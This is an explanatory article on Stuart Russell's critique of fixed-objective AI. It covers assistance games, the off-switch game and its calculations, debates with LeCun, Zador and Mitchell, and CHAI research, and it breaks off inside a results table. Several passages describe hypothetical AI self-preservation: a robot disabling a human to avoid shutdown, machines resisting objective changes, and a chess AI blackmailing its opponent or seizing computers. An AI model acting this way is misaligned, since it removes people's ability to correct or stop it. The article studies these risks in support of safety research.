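# Stuart Russell's critique of the "standard model" of AI and its influence on machine learning, 2019–2022

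## What Russell argued in 2019, and the mathematics behind it

Stuart Russell is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley. He and Peter Norvig wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a textbook that more than 1,300 universities use. In October 2019 he published *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, a book for general readers that he hoped would also lead specialists to rethink their assumptions. Its main claim is that AI research has worked from a mistaken definition of success, in which people give a machine an objective and the machine counts as more intelligent the better it achieves that objective. Russell thinks this approach becomes dangerous as machines grow more capable. He proposed machines that pursue what people want while remaining uncertain about what that is.

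The technical work behind the proposal predates the book. Since 2016 Russell had led the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, which began with a grant of over $5.5 million from the Open Philanthropy Project, according to the Future of Life Institute. One of its main purposes was to study the value alignment problem, which is how to make a machine's objective agree with what people want. The mathematics in this section comes mostly from two papers Russell wrote with Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel. Hadfield-Menell was a doctoral student advised by the other three, according to the podcast AXRP (2021).

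### The standard model

In *Human Compatible*, Russell uses "standard model" to mean building machines that optimize a fixed objective supplied by people. He traces this practice to an old idea about human rationality, that people are intelligent insofar as they act in ways likely to get them what they want. AI researchers applied the same definition to machines, but machines have no objectives of their own, so people have to supply them.

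The pattern extends well beyond AI. In search, a programmer supplies a cost for each step and a test for the goal, and the program looks for the sequence of steps that reaches the goal at the lowest total cost. GPS route finders work this way. In reinforcement learning, the programmer supplies a reward function, and the program learns from experience the behaviour that earns the highest expected total reward. Statisticians choose a loss function, which measures how bad each prediction error is, and fit the model that minimises the expected loss. Control engineers, whose systems fly jumbo jets and run insulin pumps, write a cost function that measures how far a system strays from the desired behaviour. In all four cases the machine treats the objective as exactly right, and nothing it observes afterwards counts as evidence against it.

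In his later essay *If We Succeed* (2022), Russell credits this approach with the programs that beat the world champions at chess and Go. He describes it as an extreme special case of his own proposal, suitable wherever people can state the relevant objective completely and correctly. Chess meets this condition because its rules define a win.

### From a wrong objective to a loss of control

Russell argues that outside games, nobody can write the objective down. He uses "human preferences" to mean how a person ranks complete possible futures, including uncertain ones, and no programmer could list everything that matters to such a ranking. A machine that optimizes an incomplete list has no reason to protect whatever the list omits. Russell's standard illustration is King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold, got exactly that, and lost his food and his daughter. The same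 mistake is easy to make on a small scale. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats an example from the 2010 edition of the textbook, in which a designer rewards a vacuum robot for each act of cleaning up dirt. The best policy under that reward is to keep dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again indefinitely.

An error in the objective does more harm as the system becomes more capable. A vacuum robot too simple to discover the dumping trick will just clean the floor, and its designer may never notice that the reward was wrong. A more capable optimizer finds the gap between what the designer wrote and what the designer meant. Russell wrote on a 2020 lecture slide, "The better the AI, the worse the outcome!" The book's present-day example is the software that selects content on social media. If the objective is clicks, and people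 with more extreme views click more predictably, then an algorithm can raise its score by making users' views more extreme. Russell also blames such algorithms for a good deal of recent political history, a much larger claim, but his argument depends only on the incentive existing.

Russell argues that people can't count on being able to switch a machine off, because a machine with almost any fixed objective would do worse at that objective once switched off, and so has a reason to prevent it. His best-known line is that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Some AI researchers had argued that a machine would resist only if someone programmed a drive for self-preservation into it. The coffee example is meant to show that no such drive is necessary, because the machine has to stay on to fetch the coffee. The argument applies only to machines that can foresee being switched off and have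 some means of stopping it, which a route finder does not. Russell therefore treats the problem as one that grows with capability, and he quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people who cannot interfere effectively with a machine need to be certain that they have given it "the purpose which we really desire".

Russell's alternative rests on three principles, which he intends as guidance for designers rather than as rules to program in. The machine's only aim should be to satisfy human preferences as far as possible. It should start out uncertain what those preferences are. Its evidence about them should ultimately come from human behaviour, which Russell defines very broadly to include commands, choices, requests and failures to act. The fourth edition of the textbook later included a version of the same argument for students.

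### Assistance games

The 2016 paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turns these principles into a game with two players, a human and a robot. They called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL); Russell now calls it an assistance game. Its ingredients are:

- a set of world states s, with a set of actions for the human and another for the robot;
- a rule giving the probability of each next state, once both players have acted;
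- a set of possible values for a parameter θ, where each value stands for one thing the human might want;
- a reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state, on both players' actions and on θ;
- a prior, meaning a probability distribution over the starting state and θ;
- a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

Play begins with a random draw of the starting state and θ. Only the human sees θ. At every step both players observe the state, act, and see each other's actions, and both receive the same reward R. The robot therefore has a fixed aim, to maximize the human's reward, without knowing what the reward is. It starts from a prior over θ and updates by Bayes' rule as the human acts, giving more probability to values of θ that would have made the observed action likely and less to the others. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the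 best pair of strategies depends on the past only through this belief. The proof reduces the game to a planning problem for a single agent with hidden information, which is far easier than the general two-player case but still hard to solve at any realistic size.

Inverse reinforcement learning, which Russell had helped to found around 2000, infers a reward function from someone's behaviour. Having a robot optimize the reward it infers from a person creates two problems. First, a robot that watches a person drink coffee every morning might try to get coffee for itself. The assistance game easily avoids this, because the reward can be defined as the *human* having coffee. The second, more fundamental problem is that inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person acts as though alone, doing the task as efficiently as possible, but a person who knows that a robot is watching would often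 do better to teach it.

In the paper's small example, a human values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The human makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, a very slight preference for staples. A person acting as though alone makes two staples, worth 1.02, but the robot then infers a stronger preference for staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. A person who makes one of each loses 0.02 immediately, but the robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50. At the best equilibrium, the human makes one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, while someone acting as though alone would do so only when θ is exactly one half.

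Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested the idea in simulation, on a grid where a robot had to learn which places were valuable. Across 500 random reward functions, the robot estimated the reward better from demonstrations chosen to teach it than from efficient expert demonstrations, on every measure they used. The demonstrators were algorithms, though, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people teach.

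### Uncertainty that averages out

Doubt alone does not make a machine cautious. Suppose a machine has to decide whether to book a hotel. Based on its information, the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to its user, with every value equally likely, and it has no way to find out more. The average is 10, so a machine that maximizes expected value will book, just as it would if it knew the booking was worth 10.

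This is a general fact about expected value. If no further evidence about the reward can arrive, a planner can replace the whole distribution over reward functions with their average without losing any expected reward. It is then back in the standard model, with the average as its fixed objective. The 2016 paper proves that when a robot learns from a person and then works alone, its best policy after the learning phase is to treat the average θ as the true value. For example, a robot whose belief about θ is spread evenly between 0 and 1/3 acts as if θ were 1/6 and makes 90 staples.

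In his 2022 essay, Russell writes that unresolvable uncertainty about objectives can be "integrated out" of any decision problem, but that this step is invalid when the machine can still acquire evidence about the true objective. He says the main difference between the standard model and his alternative is that, in the alternative, information about preferences flows from people to machines while the machines are running. On this account, safety comes from combining uncertainty about the objective with a continuing source of evidence about it. Without that source, the machine is an ordinary optimizer whose objective is an average over the possible ones.

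### The off-switch game

The off-switch game is the simplest case in which that evidence matters. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016; published in conference proceedings in 2017) gives a robot three options. It can take an action at once, bypassing the human; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The human knows the action's value to them, U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over U.

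Russell's book works through the game with the hotel booking, and *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives the same numbers. The value of booking is uniformly distributed from −40 to 60, so it has a 60% chance of being positive, with an average of 30 in that case, and a 40% chance of being negative, with an average of −20.

| Robot's choice | Booking is good (60%) | Booking is bad (40%) | Expected value |
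|---|---|---|---|
| Book at once | 30 | −20 | 10 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to the human | 30 | 0 | 18 |

Deferring has an expected value 8 higher than acting immediately, because the human prevents an expected loss of 8 (40% of 20). The robot loses nothing by waiting, since a human who judges correctly blocks only bad bookings.

The same reasoning holds in general. If the human always judges correctly, deferring yields the larger of U and 0. The average of that is never lower than the average of U, which the robot gets by acting, or 0, which it gets by switching off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to such a human is therefore never worse than either option, and is strictly better whenever the robot gives some probability to U being positive and some to it being negative. The theorem still holds when the robot is highly confident, but the advantage is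 smaller. The paper compares the result to a standard theorem of decision theory, that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision.

All of this depends on the robot treating the human's decision as evidence. If it assumes the off switch is triggered at random, deferring only adds a chance of losing a good action or carrying out a bad one, so it is never better than the best alternative.

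### Humans who make mistakes

People do not always judge correctly. The following extension of the hotel example is this reference's own illustration, and appears in neither the book nor the 2017 paper. Let the human make the wrong decision with probability e, whatever the booking is worth. With probability 1 − e the robot gets the 18 from before. With probability e the human blocks the good bookings and approves the bad ones, which is worth 40% of −20, or −8. The expected value of deferring is

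18(1 − e) − 8e = 18 − 26e.

Booking at once is still worth 10, so deferring is better only if e is below 8/26, about 0.31. At e = 0.5 the human chooses at random, and deferring is worth 5, halfway between the values of booking at once and doing nothing.

A human can easily meet the requirement of being wrong less than 31% of the time, but this threshold falls quickly as the robot grows more confident. Neth makes a similar calculation with a value spread evenly between −10 and 90, so that the robot is 90% sure the booking is good. Booking at once is worth 40 and deferring to a perfect judge is worth 40.5, so the robot does better to book without asking if the human is wrong more than about 1.2% of the time.

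A fixed error rate can undervalue deferring, since people probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a "noisily rational" human, who lets the action go ahead with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means more noise. With β = 10 in the hotel example, this person gets a booking worth 5 wrong 38% of the time and a booking worth 40 wrong less than 2% of the time. The overall error rate is about 13.7%, and deferring is worth about 16.5. If the same error rate applied equally to every booking, deferring would be worth 14.4.

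For this kind of analysis, with a normal distribution over U, the paper gives an exact formula for how much the robot gains by deferring, compared with its best alternative:

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C).

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the robot's belief, π(U) is the probability that the human lets the action go ahead, π′ is its slope, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The subtracted part is what the robot would expect to lose if the human overruled it at random. The other part is the value of the human's judgement, which grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the human's decisions follow U. A robot that is certain of U gains nothing from asking, and it will defer only to a human who never errs. "The Off-Switch Game" argues that refusing to defer is sometimes right, for example when a self-driving car is taking a toddler to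 preschool and should not offer the toddler an off switch.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the assumptions about the shape of the robot's belief and of the human's errors, calling them "typically not realistic". In the general case, whether the robot defers depends on five statistics of the situation. Russell therefore overstates the result in the opening chapter of *Human Compatible* when he writes that uncertain machines "will necessarily defer to humans", since the theorem supports this only for a human who judges correctly.

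Designers cannot solve this problem by making the machine as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that receives a noisy signal of what its customer wants, and found that it was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the evidence warranted. Extra uncertainty strengthened the robot's incentive to defer but made it less helpful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. This poses a problem for applying the idea to very capable systems, which will have a great many actions available.

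The game also covers a single decision, and the human's response is the robot's only source of information about U. The authors concede that with other sources available, a robot might disable its switch, learn what it needs elsewhere and then decide. Rohin Shah, who summarized the book and both papers for the Alignment Newsletter, made much the same objection but was not very worried by it, because a robot that disabled its switch and then did nothing until it understood its user better would hardly be a catastrophe. Shah expected really bad outcomes only if the robot became confident in the wrong reward. Critics raised that possibility under two names, misspecification, where the prior or the model of human behaviour is wrong, and fully updated deference, where the machine expects to learn nothing more from people.

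## First reviews and the fourth edition of the textbook, 2019–2020

Russell wrote *Human Compatible* for three audiences. He wanted the public to understand what AI is, and economists, psychologists and philosophers to help work out how behaviour reveals preferences and how a machine should act for many people at once. He asked more of AI researchers, saying in an episode of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019), released the day the book came out, that the first phase of their field should perhaps end because they could not keep using the standard model.

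He tried to make this easier to accept by describing his own model as "a strictly more general case". An assistance game reduces to the standard model when the prior puts all its probability on one value of θ, so researchers could keep their existing methods for problems where they know the objective. Russell also had a commercial argument, which Rohin Shah, then a graduate student at CHAI, recounted in his summary of the book. Machines built on the standard model, Russell argued, are bad at learning what people want, and customers would pay well for machines that are good at it, such as an assistant that knows when they like to hold meetings.

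The claim about generality is correct, but the more general model is much harder to compute with. Researchers had little reason to accept that difficulty unless they thought the standard model was dangerous, and several prominent researchers didn't think it was.

### Would a machine protect itself?

Less than two weeks before the book appeared, Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador published *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) in Scientific American. They argued that people expect intelligent machines to seek power because intelligence and dominance went together in human evolution. Machines did not evolve, so they have no survival instinct unless someone builds one in. Even among animals, intelligence does not always come with a drive to dominate. Orangutans are highly intelligent but live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance.

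LeCun posted the article on Facebook, where Russell and others joined the discussion. A reader later preserved the thread under the title *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. "Instrumental convergence" is the idea that machines with very different goals would have the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on.

Russell answered by turning his coffee example into a toy problem. A human has a chance p of switching the robot off along the way, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The only reward is 1 for the coffee. The robot's expected reward is 1 − p if it leaves the human alone and 1 if it presses the button, so the best plan includes pressing the button, however small p is.

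Zador objected that real robots would face retaliation. In the toy problem, if pressing the button creates a chance q that other people stop the robot, pressing is worth 1 − q and is the better plan only when q is smaller than p. Zador thought that attacking humans would almost never be the best plan, and that an all-powerful robot could just as well put a force field around its off switch. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he is trying to avoid. Zador had a good point about killer robots, but the book's argument requires only a robot with some easy way to keep itself running.

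LeCun said he understood the argument but thought it mattered only if people clever enough to build superintelligent machines were foolish enough to give them objectives without safeguards. He compared the concern to worrying about cars without brakes. He said designers would put safety terms in the objective and add new ones when problems appeared. If that failed, they could build a second machine specialized to neutralize the first, and he expected the specialized machine to win if the two had similar computing power.

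Another participant, the AI researcher Francesca Rossi, asked why anyone would build a machine that was not aligned with human values. Russell said that people were doing it all the time, citing software that maximizes clicks on social media, among other examples. LeCun pointed out that Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier and had dropped time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell thought this proved his point, since the company had put the wrong objective into a system that reaches billions of people.

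By the end, LeCun had listed points on which he thought they might agree: nobody can predict every consequence of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update a machine's objective, and they should be able to do some of this by teaching it rather than reprogramming it. This is fairly close to Russell's proposal, but it overlooks that a machine with a fixed objective has the same reason to resist a new objective as it has to resist being switched off. Facebook's software had no means of resisting, and LeCun's plan works only if much more capable systems have none either.

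Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, suggested that the real disagreement might be about acceptable risk. LeCun and Zador seemed satisfied with a 99.9% chance (Bengio's figure) of fixing a misaligned objective, while Russell was not, given the stakes. Bengio thought people might well solve the problem, but worried that as systems become more powerful, each mistake would do more damage and leave less time to react. He also liked Russell's idea of a machine that avoids an action when unsure whether it would hurt people.

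### Would an intelligent machine have common sense?

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell made a different objection in the New York Times, in *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'* (2019). Russell had imagined a superintelligent climate system that restores carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels by reducing the human population to zero. Mitchell doubted that a machine with so little common sense could be superintelligent. In her view, human intelligence is a tightly integrated whole, and its emotions and apparent biases may be part of what makes it general. She argued that a generally intelligent machine would develop its goals along with its other abilities, from living in human society, rather than have an objective inserted by someone, and that its values and social judgement would temper how it pursued those goals. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute, writing in *Nature*,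 similarly struggled to see any intelligence in Russell's examples.

Russell had already answered a version of this objection from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who thought that no program could be smart enough to subvert human society without understanding the problems it was causing. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), an article based on a chapter of the book, Russell replied that the machine might understand those problems and still not regard them as bad. He relied on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. For example, making a self-driving car a better driver will not make it refuse to go to addresses divisible by 17.

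This shows that a machine can know what people want without acting on it, but not how often that will happen in machines people actually build, which is what Mitchell was guessing about. She admitted that she could not prove her view. She and Russell later debated on the Munk Debates podcast, and *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, a listener's account, concludes that they meant different things by "intelligent". Russell meant the ability to steer the future towards a wide variety of goals, while Mitchell also included understanding what people really mean when they give incomplete instructions. If the listener is right, Mitchell could refuse to call Russell's climate system intelligent without giving any reason to think that nobody will build it.

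Other sceptics accepted that the danger was possible but saw no need to work on it yet. The AI researcher Andrew Ng had compared it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In the same article, Russell replied that when to start depends on how long a solution takes as well as on when the danger arrives. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, he argued, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work. The psychologist Steven Pinker expected the safety culture of advanced societies to deal with the risks. Russell answered that a safety culture consists of people pointing out how things could fail, and that he was doing this with the standard model. This is a fair reply to the suggestion that people should stop raising the subject, but it does not show how urgent the work is.

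### Objections from people who shared the worry

People who already worried about AI mostly welcomed the book, partly because of its author. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) called it important "as an artifact", because it proved that top scientists now thought AI safety was worth writing books about. Some of the most useful criticism came from people who had worked at Russell's centre.

Shah agreed with the change of model but disagreed with the book about where powerful AI would come from. Russell expected it to need several conceptual breakthroughs, for example in understanding language and planning at many levels of detail. Shah thought that learning alone might be enough, and that OpenAI and DeepMind seemed to be working on that assumption. If so, designers would face a problem that the book leaves out, known as inner alignment, in which a trained system may pursue a goal different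 from its training objective.

This can happen because training adjusts a neural network until its behaviour scores well, without writing an objective into it, and several different goals can produce equally good scores on the same training examples. Suppose a robot learns to fetch coffee in offices where the coffee machine always stands beside a red door. It may have learned to look for coffee machines or for red doors, and its designers will find out which only when they move it to a different office. LeCun had touched on the same fact in the Facebook thread, when he offered the reassurance that the AI systems of 2019 were trained in advance and then ran "with no regards to the objective".

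The problem could also affect Russell's proposal. Developers could reward a system throughout its training for serving people whose preferences it has to infer, and the system could still learn a crude substitute for those preferences, with no uncertainty about it. The three principles specify what a machine should aim at but offer no method for checking that a trained network has that aim. Shah suspected that inner alignment would not be an issue if AI developed as Russell expected. The field has since advanced mainly by training larger networks, so the objection has become more important.

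Shah also thought it would be extremely hard to get the model connecting preferences to behaviour exactly right. A machine that accepts correction lets people fix mistakes in that model as they come up, but he was not sure this would be enough. Russell and the Future of Life Institute discussed a stronger version of this difficulty. The researcher Stuart Armstrong had argued that behaviour reveals nothing about preferences without some assumption about how rational the person is. In principle, the chess champion Garry Kasparov might have wanted to lose every game and been so irrational that he kept playing winning moves. Russell thought this made the word "preference" meaningless. He proposed assuming a minimal rationality, meaning that people generally make the obvious choice when there is one. Under that assumption, someone who takes a $1,000 bill over a lump of coal prefers the money.

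That assumption gives a machine a starting point, but it doesn't help much with difficult choices. Russell's example is Lee Sedol, who lost at Go to the program AlphaGo. A machine that assumed he was perfectly rational would infer that he wanted to lose. To avoid this mistake, it needs an account of how people go wrong when a decision is too hard for them, and Russell said that developing one was a task for empirical psychology.

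Alex Turner, who had spent two summers at CHAI, worried mainly about how many parts of the plan had to work. The machine needs good models of human error and of what people believe, and a way to identify, within its learned model of the world, the person it is supposed to serve. If it identifies something slightly different, it may serve the preferences of something other than that person. Turner preferred designs in which errors do less damage, such as a machine that predicts how highly a person would rate each possible action after long thought, and then takes the action with the highest predicted rating. This design also relies on human judgement, but the machine does not search for the plan that maximizes an inferred reward, so Turner thought a wrong prediction was unlikely to make the machine act against people. Turner still considered the book important for AI specialists to read.

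### What changed in the fourth edition

Russell could also reach AI researchers by changing the textbook many of them learn from. The first edition, from the mid-1990s, had a section called "What If We Do Succeed?" Russell later told the Future of Life Institute that this section was "a little equivocal", saying that people might lose control or might enjoy a golden age, and opting for optimism. The third edition, dated 2010, gave more room to writers such as Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thought a loss of control was a real possibility. The fourth edition, published in 2020, was the first Russell wrote after his own change of mind, which he dates to about 2013.

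In the third edition of *Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Norvig mostly attributed concerns about existential risk to other people. In the opening chapter of the fourth, they argue in their own voice that the standard model is "probably not the right model in the long run". The preface also changes the stated goal of AI. Earlier editions defined it as creating systems that try to maximize expected utility, with human designers supplying the objective. Russell and Norvig no longer assume that the system knows the objective, and they expect it to learn what to maximize and to behave well while still uncertain about it.

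Section 1.1.5, "Beneficial machines", uses a self-driving car to show why designers cannot easily specify the right objective in advance. Reaching the destination safely sounds like a reasonable objective, but every trip carries some risk of injury, so a car that put safety strictly first would never leave the garage. Someone has to decide how much risk a faster trip is worth, how much the car may annoy other drivers, and how gently it should brake for its passenger's comfort. In a laboratory or simulator, designers can reset the system and correct the objective, but a car on the road may hurt someone before they correct it.

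Russell and Norvig then return to chess, where a machine that could reason about more than the game might try to win by blackmailing its opponent or taking over extra computers. A complete definition of winning is therefore enough only if the machine can do nothing except play chess.

The technical material is spread over four chapters, and the Global Edition, which Pearson sells outside the United States, numbers them differently.

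| US edition | Global Edition | New material |
|---|---|---|
| 16, Making Simple Decisions | 15 | Why a machine that is unsure of the human's objective has reason to let people switch it off |
| 18, Multiagent Decision Making | 17 | Assistance games |
| 22, Reinforcement Learning | 23 | Learning preferences through inverse reinforcement learning |
| 27, Philosophy, Ethics, and Safety of AI | 28 | Why choices are an imperfect guide to preferences, and why preferences may be inconsistent |

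The textbook's introduction overstates the result in chapter 16. Russell and Norvig write that a machine has a positive incentive to let itself be switched off "if and only if" it is uncertain about the human objective. "The Off-Switch Game" showed that this incentive also depends on how good the human's judgment is.

### How far the new material reaches

Russell and Norvig concede in the first chapter that almost all the technical material in the book still follows the standard model. They call this "perhaps unfortunate" and explain that almost all AI research had followed it too. A textbook has to teach the methods that exist, and in 2020 they could point to only what they call some early results in the new framework.

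Russell and Norvig devote pages 543 to 547 of the Global Edition, which has more than 1,100 pages, to "Unknown Preferences". The section follows the one on the value of information, where the third edition had a section on expert systems. Apprenticeship and inverse reinforcement learning take up about three more pages. By a rough count from the contents pages, this and the pages on unknown preferences make up less than 1% of the main text. The total rises to about 3% with the introduction's section on risks and benefits and the whole 19-page section on ethics, though this includes material on privacy, fairness and the future of work. Assistance games have no section of their own in the contents.

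Norvig's emphasis seems to have been milder than Russell's. According to a summary by the Foresight Institute, he said in a talk that the difficult part of AI is deciding what to optimize, not the algorithms. Many researchers who work within the standard model would agree, and they could respond by choosing their objectives more carefully, which Russell thinks will not be enough.

On its page for the fourth edition of Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence*, Pearson says that more than 1,500 universities use the book, up from the older figure of 1,300. Pearson does not break this down by edition or chapter, so the figure is evidence that many students own or borrow the textbook, but very weak evidence that they study uncertain objectives. Instructors select chapters from a book this long, and some keep an old edition for years. A 2023 course at UT Austin still assigned the third edition.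 Its listed topics included decision theory and the value of information, where unknown preferences would naturally be taught, but did not include unknown preferences. This course may not be typical, but it shows that a university can use the book without teaching the new material.

Pearson lists no fifth edition, and the 2024 Global Edition of *Artificial Intelligence* is still the fourth. Students who do reach "Unknown Preferences" are therefore learning the framework roughly as it stood in 2020.

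## Research, lectures and training on human feedback, 2020–2022

Russell and Norvig could include only early results in the 2020 textbook because the framework was unfinished. That September, in *CHAI 2020 Progress Report*, Russell (2020) described his centre's progress and his plans for it. CHAI then had nine faculty investigators and around 30 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. It sent most of its papers to the most selective machine learning and robotics conferences because Russell wanted the whole field to adopt the new model, not only people already working on AI safety.

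### Rebuilding AI one area at a time

Russell proposed rebuilding each branch of AI, including search, game playing, planning and reinforcement learning, without the assumption that the machine knows its objective. He repeated the call in his 2022 essay, writing that each area raises the same two questions: how to represent the machine's initial uncertainty about what people want, and how information about what they want should reach the machine while it is running.

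In route finding, for example, an ordinary planner has a fixed penalty for tolls, while a rebuilt one would treat the driver's dislike of tolls as unknown. If the toll road and the free road share their first ten miles, the planner could start the trip at once and ask the driver about tolls before the fork. To do that, it would need a search algorithm that includes asking a question as a possible step and can work out whether the answer might change the route.

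Russell thought researchers were unlikely to abandon the standard model until someone had shown that its replacement worked in practice. He suggested demonstrating this in recommender systems, digital assistants and personal robots, and said CHAI was only in the first phase of that work.

The plan also fit Russell's forecast for AI. In the 2022 essay he thought it likely that, over the coming decade, researchers would turn away from training single networks end to end and return to modular systems built on logic and probability. Such systems would contain planners and search algorithms that researchers could rebuild. So far the field has mostly moved away from such systems, and a large language model has no separate planner whose objective a designer could replace with a probability distribution.

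### Learning and acting at the same time

Rohin Shah and colleagues made the case for assistance games in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020). They compared assistance with reward learning, in which one module estimates what the person wants and another acts on that estimate. In an assistance game, a single system does both, so it can make plans that depend on what it expects to learn later.

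Shah explained the difference with an example in 2022 on TalkRL, a podcast about reinforcement learning. A robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. She may want apple, blueberry or cherry, and if all three are equally likely, a guess has a two in three chance of being wrong. The crust is the same for every filling, so the robot can make it, wait for Alice to come home, ask her which filling she wants and finish the pie. A reward learner cannot form this plan because its acting module cannot ask questions and its learning module cannot bake.

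Combining preference learning with planning also helps the robot choose its questions. A household robot built only to learn Alice's preferences might ask where she would hide if Martians landed. Her answer would reveal something about her preferences, but a robot that also plans its own actions can predict that it will probably never need to know. The combined robot can also help while it is still learning from watching her. If Alice starts collecting ingredients for a pie, it can fetch the mixing bowl, whereas a robot that learns her preferences before acting would watch her bake one pie and help with the next.

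Shah and colleagues proved that reward learning is equivalent to a restricted assistance game in which all communication happens in an opening phase and the robot then acts without learning further. In the acting phase, the robot averages over its remaining uncertainty and so optimizes a fixed objective, as in the standard model. They also considered alternating between the learning and acting modules, for example every ten steps, but argued that this does not fix the problem because neither module can take the other into account when planning.

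All of this describes an ideal robot that solves the game perfectly, which is rarely practical. If Alice had just 20 independent yes-or-no preferences, the robot would have to update the probabilities of more than a million possible reward functions whenever she acted. Shah said he did not plan to work on algorithms for this himself, because he thought the paper was mainly valuable as a guide to how AI systems should reason. Progress on algorithms has been slow. In 2026 Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, including Russell, presented what they call the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated assistance games in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*.

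In an assistance game, the human and the robot also need to understand each other's signals. In the paperclip example, making one of each item signals to the robot that the person is nearly indifferent, but only if the robot interprets it that way. In his doctoral thesis, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied a related game in which the human uses actions purely as a code. The pair can learn as fast as possible if they share the code, but can do arbitrarily badly otherwise.

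### When an incomplete objective does harm

Russell's criticism of the standard model relied mostly on examples such as King Midas. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) looked for the exact conditions under which leaving something out of an objective hurts the user. In their model, the user cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so the attributes cannot all increase forever. The robot maximizes an objective that includes only some of them.

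If the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its objective ends up at its lowest possible value. The proof is that if a missing attribute could still be lowered, the robot could trade some of it for a little more of an attribute in its objective, so it would not yet have settled.

Their example is a content platform whose designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose that none can fall below zero and that the platform starts with 1 each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of diversity and well-being, for a total of 16. Its software optimizes only the sum of revenue and engagement. At first the total value can rise to 20, with 5 of each. But the software keeps going until it has about 7.1 each of revenue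 and engagement and none of the other two. The total value is then about 14.1, less than at the start, even though the sum the software optimizes has risen from 2 to 14.1.

The loss in this example is limited because diversity and well-being cannot go below zero. The paper's main theorem describes when the loss has no limit. Its condition is that, for every level of utility u, the set of possible states worth at least u to the person is compact (closed and bounded). Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. If the condition holds and some neglected attribute can fall far enough, optimizing any fixed incomplete objective eventually takes the person below any given level of utility. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that without the condition there is no such guarantee.

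The condition typically holds because of diminishing returns, as each extra unit of revenue becomes worth less relative to the other things given up for it. It fails if two attributes can be exchanged one for one forever and the person values them equally, because a robot that turns one into the other then does no harm, however long it continues.

In his thesis, Hadfield-Menell compares this problem to overfitting, which is familiar to machine-learning researchers. An overfitted classifier has learned the noise in its training examples, so it scores well on the goal its designers could write down but badly on new data, where they wanted it to work.

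Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The first is for the robot to leave the unmentioned attributes exactly as they are. Any gain in its score is then a real gain for the person, but it is hard to protect many things that nobody has written down. The second is for the person to replace the objective at regular intervals, each time naming the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they require. This guarantees improvement for a while if the robot does not waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for the person to keep up, and does not interfere with the updates.

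This is close to LeCun's 2019 suggestion that designers could add safety terms as problems appeared. The theorem gives his plan some support, but under conditions that Russell doubts a very capable machine would meet. The paper strengthens Russell's case against fixed objectives, but it doesn't test his alternative, because the robot in its model is never uncertain about its objective.

### Recommender systems that change their users

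An assistance game normally takes the person's preferences as fixed. Russell acknowledged in the progress report that this could produce machines that freely change what people want, since some preferences are easier to satisfy than others. He had already accused social media algorithms of doing so. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan, Russell and Hadfield-Menell developed a way to detect this effect before a company deploys a new algorithm.

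They trained a neural network on records of what a recommender had shown its users and what the users chose, so that it could predict how preferences would change under a different recommender. Because people's tastes change anyway, they judged the predicted changes against two rough baselines: the preferences users started with, and the "natural" preferences users would develop if the recommender showed them items at random. A recommender scores well on a baseline if the items its users chose would also have appealed to them under those preferences.

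Carroll and colleagues simulated users whose preferences drift towards whatever the recommender makes convenient. These users were more predictable when they held certain preferences, so a recommender could gain engagement by shifting them towards those preferences. The researchers compared algorithms that maximize immediate engagement with algorithms that plan for the long term, each with and without a penalty for departing from the baselines.

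| Recommender | Engagement | Value by original preferences | Value by natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
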